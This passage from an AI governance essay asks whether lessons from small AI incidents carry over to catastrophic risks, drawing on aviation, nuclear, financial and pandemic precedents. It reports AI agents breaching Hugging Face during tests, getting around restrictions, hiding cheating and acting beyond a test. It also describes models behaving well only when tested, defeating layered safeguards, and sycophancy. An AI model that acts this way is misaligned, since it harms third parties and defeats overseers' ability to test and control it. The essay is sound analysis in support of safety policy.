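Not all AI companies oppose mandatory rules. OpenAI called for national safety requirements in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The strongest objections are to badly designed reporting, with vague definitions, immediate publication and no protection for those who report honestly. A government could avoid much of the problem by collecting near-miss reports confidentially and reserving public reports for serious incidents. None of the four laws in force or about to take effect requires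 companies to report near misses.

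## Which of these patterns fits AI?

Even if companies reported every near miss, the reports would help prevent a disaster only if lessons from today's AI models still applied to much more capable ones. OpenAI's case for releasing its systems gradually also depends on those lessons carrying over.

### OpenAI's case for gradual release

In its 2023 plan for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, OpenAI argued that a gradual transition would be better than a sudden one. If a company releases a series of increasingly capable systems, it said, people can see what they do, and governments can write rules "while the stakes are relatively low". Releasing weaker versions first also means fewer situations with only "one shot to get it right".

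OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans if the dangers of releasing a system, such as helping malicious people, began to outweigh the benefits. It also thought AI companies should submit to independent audits before new releases, and wanted public standards for when to stop training a model.

Two years later, OpenAI went further in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), claiming that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. It said it had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. A company can only practise for such a jump by treating weak systems as more dangerous than they seem, which OpenAI said it had done in 2019 when it initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model. It now saw AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, and thought it could learn something from each about the next. But it warned that insights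 from earlier models were "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who worked on the release of GPT-2, disputed this history. According to *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), he said the company had released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each one, and that none of this caution came from expecting a sudden jump. He was more worried about the burden of proof, because he read OpenAI as suggesting that people with concerns would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and that otherwise the company should "just keep shipping". The engineers who wanted to postpone Challenger's launch faced a similar demand for proof.

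Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that gradual release works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's new models would always be similar enough to the previous ones. Downer's explanation of why airliners are safe also depends on new designs being similar to earlier ones.

Another weakness in the argument is that a model can cause harm before it is released. In July 2026, agents taking part in OpenAI's own tests broke into Hugging Face. Gradual release can limit how quickly the public encounters a new model, but the company has to run the model before it knows what the model can do.

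### Investing in resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are also optimistic, for different reasons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will resemble earlier technologies such as electricity, whose effects depended on how quickly organisations could adapt to them. They think nobody can reliably predict the harms, so governments should invest in *resilience*, a system's capacity to deal with harm.

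One of their examples is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords or money. An AI model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it will be used for advertising or fraud. The best defences are therefore email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, secure operating systems and staff training. For biological weapons, they favour screening orders for dangerous materials over trying to build a model that nobody can misuse.

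They argue that the same defences would help against *misalignment*, when an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or user. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could settle the question. They also expect organisations to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it more power.

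This is a good reason to expect people to catch systems that lack common sense, but a weaker reason to expect them to catch a system that behaves well in minor tasks and differently in important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. They consider it important, but call it "a mere engineering problem".

Narayanan and Kapoor defend resilience further in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). For years, automated tools that anyone can download have been far better than people at finding certain software flaws. Defenders used them to repair their own systems, so the tools ended up improving security. But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites for a period in the early internet, and that AI could give attackers a similar advantage for a time. Schools, hospitals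 and power grids would be especially exposed.

The record of earlier crises supports part of their case. The FDIC's routine for closing failed banks and Taiwan's epidemic command centre both worked in crises that nobody had predicted in detail. But governments have to pay for such capacity year after year, and Canada let its stock of protective equipment expire. In a talk at a World Bank conference, Narayanan summed up the world's preparedness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track". The 2026 essay, however, calls the American government's efforts on resilience underwhelming and blames this partly on the number of agencies that would have to cooperate.

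*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that AI's effects may be gradual only at first. The early years would then be a poor guide to the later ones, just as the calm markets of the mid-2000s were a poor guide to what followed.

### The argument that there is no second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI. They think that learning from small failures cannot work for the largest danger, *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people. They make this case in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), a companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A *warning shot*, in debates about AI, is a limited event that makes a much larger future danger visible. In their view, a superintelligence that wanted to kill everyone would not make a clumsy mistake that let people stop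 it in time.

Any disaster that people survive to study would therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and people might learn the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could say that the danger came from bad people and argue for building better AI quickly to defend against the next pandemic.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that companies could find the cause of a failure. In 1967 a fire during a rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. Engineers concluded that the fire had probably started at a damaged wire near a leaking coolant pipe, and that the pure oxygen in the cabin had made it worse. NASA could fix these faults because it understood nearly every part of the spacecraft. But when an AI model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without knowing exactly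 what went wrong inside it.

Smaller failures might help prevent a disaster that kills everyone, even though nobody could learn from the disaster itself. NASA could have prevented the loss of Challenger by redesigning the joint after the first damaged seals. Early AI failures could help in the same way if they share a cause with the catastrophe. The dispute is about whether they do, and whether anyone can find that cause.

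On the second point, the investigation of the Hugging Face breach falls between Apollo 1 and the guesswork that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Investigators could reconstruct much of what the agents did and how they cooperated, but could not fully explain why the models behaved that way.

Yudkowsky and Soares, also writing in August 2025, described the world's response to warning signs as a "collective shrug". Since then, several American states have passed reporting laws, and California has sued OpenAI. The response to the events of 2026 was much larger than they expected for an incident that killed nobody, but it has not included the halt they want, and much of it concerns disclosure.

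Other people think the political effect of accidents gets too much attention. On this view, accidents are useful mainly because engineers can study them and learn some things they could not have worked out in a laboratory. Engineers can examine a real failure in detail, reproduce it under controlled conditions and test countermeasures, much as crash investigators do. OpenAI did something similar when it recreated some of its long-running model's failures to test new safeguards.

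Institutions can learn from an incident only if someone has the time and information to study it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that collecting information about incidents does not by itself produce learning or reduce risk. Investigators also need to identify the technical and organisational causes, and they need shared definitions to compare many incidents.

### How AI compares with the earlier cases

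How well experience with small incidents prepares institutions for large ones depends first on whether they have the same cause, which varies among AI dangers. An agent that gets around a restriction to finish a harmless task could, if it were more capable, get around one that protects a power grid. Learning from current incidents is most likely to help with dangers of this kind. A chatbot that invents a legal case has much less to do with a biological attack. Counting both as "AI incidents" would repeat the mistake BP's executives made when they judged the risk of an explosion by the number of workers who got hurt.

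The people able to make changes also have to bear the loss. Because of the breach, OpenAI paused some training and now faces a lawsuit, but Hugging Face had to contain the attack. Victims of fraud and harmful chatbots likewise have little control over how companies build their models. AI companies have some reason to worry about each other's mistakes, as American power companies did after Three Mile Island. But most of those power companies served separate regions, so they could help each other without losing many customers. AI companies compete for the same customers, so one that slows down for safety may lose business to a rival.

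Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, suggests that competition could also work the other way. He expects accidents to become a normal part of using AI, because companies are adding unpredictable agents to already complex systems. A company or country that limits the damage may gain larger net benefits than one that adopted AI sooner. Jackson accepts that a series of small failures could be a sign that people are learning, but warns that the losses could become too much to bear. On his argument, companies have a commercial reason to prepare, though mainly for losses that would fall on them.

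Nobody has the kind of authority over AI incidents that the NRC has over American reactors. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that unless operators, regulators and investigators are separate, as they are in aviation, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. AI companies still do much of the investigating themselves and decide most of what gets published. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a modest proposal by a researcher named Ortega that developers decide in advance which events they must report. This would leave a company less room to decide that an event was not serious after learning how it ended.

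AI differs most from aviation in its pace of change. The Boeing 737 entered service in 1968, and airlines still fly new versions of it. AI companies often replace their leading models within months. The NTSB took about a year to investigate the collision over the Potomac. An equally thorough investigation of an AI model might end after its developer had replaced it.

AI has some advantages over aviation. A popular model handles more conversations in a day than an airliner makes flights in its lifetime, so a fault that appears once in a million uses can show up quickly. A company can also correct every copy of a model that it runs itself at almost the same time, whereas airlines have to modify aircraft one by one. But a new model may need a different correction. Lessons about containing models, such as cutting off internet access during tests, should last longer than lessons about how one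 model behaves.

Institutions also have to maintain their capacity between crises. Security teams get constant practice because they deal with cyberattacks every day, which also gives their employers a reason to keep paying them. Few people have practised stopping an AI system that is spreading beyond its developer's control. Preparation for more ordinary failures is patchy too. In a 2026 Deloitte survey that Jackson cites, only one in five companies already using AI said they had mature arrangements for governing autonomous agents.

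*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that organisations using AI make near misses easy to report, protect the people who report them, and routinely turn the reports into new tests and rules. This is close to what nuclear plants did with SEE-IN. The recommendations would address several of these weaknesses, provided that people can recognise a near miss.

### What changes if a system can hide its failures

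Unlike a stuck valve, an AI model might behave better when it is being tested, if it can recognise the test and has learned that certain behaviour leads its developers to correct it. This does not require the model to have human motives.

This made-up example shows how the problem affects a good safety record. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model has a dangerous tendency. Each of its tests detects the tendency nine times out of ten and never gives a false alarm. In the second row of the table, a dangerous model has an 80 percent chance of recognising all the tests and behaving well throughout.

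| | Chance the model is dangerous after one clean test | After ten clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot hide the tendency | 1.1% | practically zero |
| It probably can | 8.4% | 8.2% |

A few clean tests are very reassuring if the model can't hide problems from them. If it probably can, even ten clean tests give the company almost no information, because they would all miss the same problem, and the company would need a different kind of evidence.

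Concealment would also distort the record of incidents. In July some of OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating, and people know about this because the attempts failed. As models improve, known cases could become rarer because the models are more honest or because they are better at hiding. Low injury rates in construction were similarly ambiguous.

Earlier institutions did face concealment by people. Employees at Davis-Besse hid evidence of corrosion, and officials in Wuhan held back news of the outbreak. Independent inspection and whistleblower protection can help against such concealment, but an inspector may not know what to look for in an AI model. Taiwan's airport fever cameras, which could not detect infected passengers who felt well, may be a closer comparison for AI.

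Narayanan and Kapoor have several answers to this. Developers can examine the inside of a model, although they admit that how much this helps depends on interpretability research. AI can also help detect deception. Some safeguards work without anyone having to trust the model. If a bank requires a person to approve every large transfer, the rule limits the damage an AI system can do, whether or not the system is honest. Such controls are probably the most durable protection companies can build from today's incidents, but they protect only against actions that someone thought to control.

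### What fraud and companion chatbots prepare people for

People already use AI for fraud, including personalised phishing emails and faked images or videos for extortion. Defending against this fraud produces better filters, stronger identity checks and staff who are used to handling suspicious messages.

Much of this would help in a large cyberattack, because many attacks begin with a stolen password, but it would not stop all of them. In May 2017 a program called WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and demanded a ransom. Training staff to recognise fraud would not have stopped it, because it got in through a known software flaw that organisations needed to fix by installing an update. The attack also disrupted many of Britain's hospitals at once, whereas a fraud department normally deals with cases one at a time.

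Fraud defences would help very little in a biological attack. Companies that sell synthetic DNA could copy banks' methods of checking customers, but a health service would still need laboratories, protective equipment and people to trace infections. East Asia's experience with SARS is far more relevant.

If an AI system escaped its developer's control, it might need money, passwords and computers, so controls on all three could slow it down. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that defences against misuse also help against misalignment. However, fraud defences are mainly designed to stop outsiders from getting access, and a developer or user may already have given an agent access for a legitimate task.

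Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, cause harm in a different way. A model may be *sycophantic*, meaning that it agrees with or flatters users even when this is bad for them. Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases in which chatbots contributed to psychosis and suicide, and note that sycophancy was still a problem months later. Companies that take these harms seriously can learn to recognise users in distress, direct them to help and follow how a long conversation develops.

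These skills are almost useless for stopping a cyberattack or treating people in an epidemic. Monitoring conversations might help a company notice someone asking for help with a biological weapon, but the company would need experts in biology, and an attacker could use a model that nobody monitors.

Sycophancy is relevant to loss of control because it is a small case of misalignment, in which training has produced a model that pleases people when its developers wanted one that helps them. In May 2025 OpenAI reported that using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training had contributed to an unusually sycophantic version of ChatGPT. The finding didn't explain what had happened inside the model, but it helped explain how training can go wrong and could apply to more serious forms of misalignment. If a company only trains a model to avoid certain sentences, it may reduce the harm to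 current users but learn little that would help with a more capable system.

### Would a warning shot lead to better rules?

Some people who fear a catastrophe hope that a smaller disaster will persuade governments to act. Past disasters and discoveries have had very different effects on international rules.

| Event | Did harm cross borders? | Existing international body | International result |
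|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Hardly | International Atomic Energy Agency | Voluntary safety reviews, but no treaty |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | UN Environment Programme | A binding treaty in 1987 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | International Atomic Energy Agency | Two binding conventions within five months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Mostly not | International Atomic Energy Agency | A non-binding action plan |
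| WannaCry, 2017 | Yes | None with clear authority | Few new rules |
| COVID-19, from 2019 | Yes | World Health Organization | An agreement in 2025 that left important parts unfinished |

Chernobyl spread radioactive material across Europe, and nobody could seriously dispute where it had come from. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had members on both sides of the Cold War and staff who could draft a treaty. The ozone treaty was also less sudden than it looks. Scientists had raised the possibility of ozone loss in 1974, and by the time the treaty was ready, the chemical company DuPont had alternatives it could sell.

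In a 2026 study, Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, drew lessons for AI from the 2008 financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19. It concluded that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if the problem is undeniable, all the major powers suffer similarly, experts have recognised authority, and ways of coordinating already exist. The financial crisis met these conditions, and governments responded with stricter capital rules and a new Financial Stability Board. COVID-19 did much more harm, but governments argued over its origin and competed for vaccines.

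Three crises are a small basis for general conclusions, and new rules do not guarantee safety. The reforms after 2008 protected the largest American banks in 2023, but regulators still had to improvise when Silicon Valley Bank failed. Chatham House measures success mainly by whether a crisis produced new institutions, so its findings are better evidence of whether governments will act than of whether their action will work.

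An AI disaster might not meet its conditions. After a biological attack, investigators might be unable to show that AI had helped, since they still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. A cyberattack by a hostile state would probably turn public anger against that state. Either attack could also lead governments to buy more AI for defence. The Hugging Face breach was unusually easy to attribute because OpenAI examined its own records and admitted responsibility.

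Chatham House therefore recommends that governments prepare before a crisis. They could draft agreements, as the United States did with limits on certain refrigerant gases years before other countries accepted them in 2016. They could also give public AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, set up response teams with their allies and decide who may order a company to restrict an AI system. They could rehearse too, although Britain's pandemic exercises show that rehearsing does little good if nobody acts on the results.

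Yudkowsky and Soares agree that people should prepare for warning shots, though they think governments should act without waiting for one. They point out that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States invaded Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials had already wanted to. A shock often helps whoever has a plan ready, even if the plan is a poor response to it.

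### Different precedents for different risks

No single precedent covers everything that people call AI risk. The table gives the closest match for several kinds of danger.

| AI risk | Closest precedent | Why it fits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents exceeding their instructions in everyday work | Aviation | Frequent events, detailed records and recurring causes | Models change quickly and may hide what they did |
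| A fault in a model that thousands of companies use | Finance before 2008 | Many firms depend on the same thing and could fail together | No equivalent of a central bank that can supply a replacement |
| A large cyberattack using AI | SARS and COVID-19 | It can spread, so early detection matters | It may spread in hours, and attackers can respond to the defence |
| A biological attack using AI | SARS and COVID-19 | The response would use the same laboratories, hospitals and equipment | Most AI incidents give health services no practice |
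| Loss of control of a very capable system | Nuclear power | A rare accident that must get past several barriers | The system may look for ways through them, and there may be no recovery |

The aviation pattern is the most hopeful, and it fits quite well with the incidents that companies are now disclosing. An agent that submits a real visa application during a test is like a pilot who descends too early and recovers. Other developers can learn from the incident and change their own tests. But airlines learned mostly from near misses that resembled known crashes, and developers don't yet have an AI catastrophe to help them judge which near misses matter most.

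The comparison with finance points to a danger that individual incident reports can miss. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if many applications rely on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit all of them. Each company could test its own use of the model carefully and still not know how many others would fail at the same moment. Long-Term Capital Management's lenders had a similar gap in their knowledge.

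For cyberattacks and epidemics, the East Asian experience gives some reason to think that practice with small events can help even when the potential disaster is far larger. Governments that acted early kept their outbreaks small enough to handle. Security teams could also contain an attack if they detected it before it spread, but they would have much less time. WannaCry spread around the world in a day and stopped largely because an independent researcher bought an internet address that turned out to disable it.

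Nuclear power is the closest match for loss of control, which is worrying because plants became much better at preventing ordinary faults without showing how they would cope with an extreme accident. OpenAI says it borrows the idea of layered defences from nuclear power and aerospace, so that every layer would have to fail before a safety incident could happen. If three layers each fail independently once in 100 attempts, all three will fail together once in a million. But if an agent can find a weakness common to all three once in 1,000 attempts, they will fail together about a thousand times as often.

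Floodwater can also defeat several safeguards at once, as it did at Fukushima, but AI agents, unlike floodwater, can search for weaknesses. In July, OpenAI's agents searched for ways around their restrictions and found some. The breach is therefore a useful warning about this danger, and it suggests that barriers may hold less well against more capable models than their record against weaker ones would imply.
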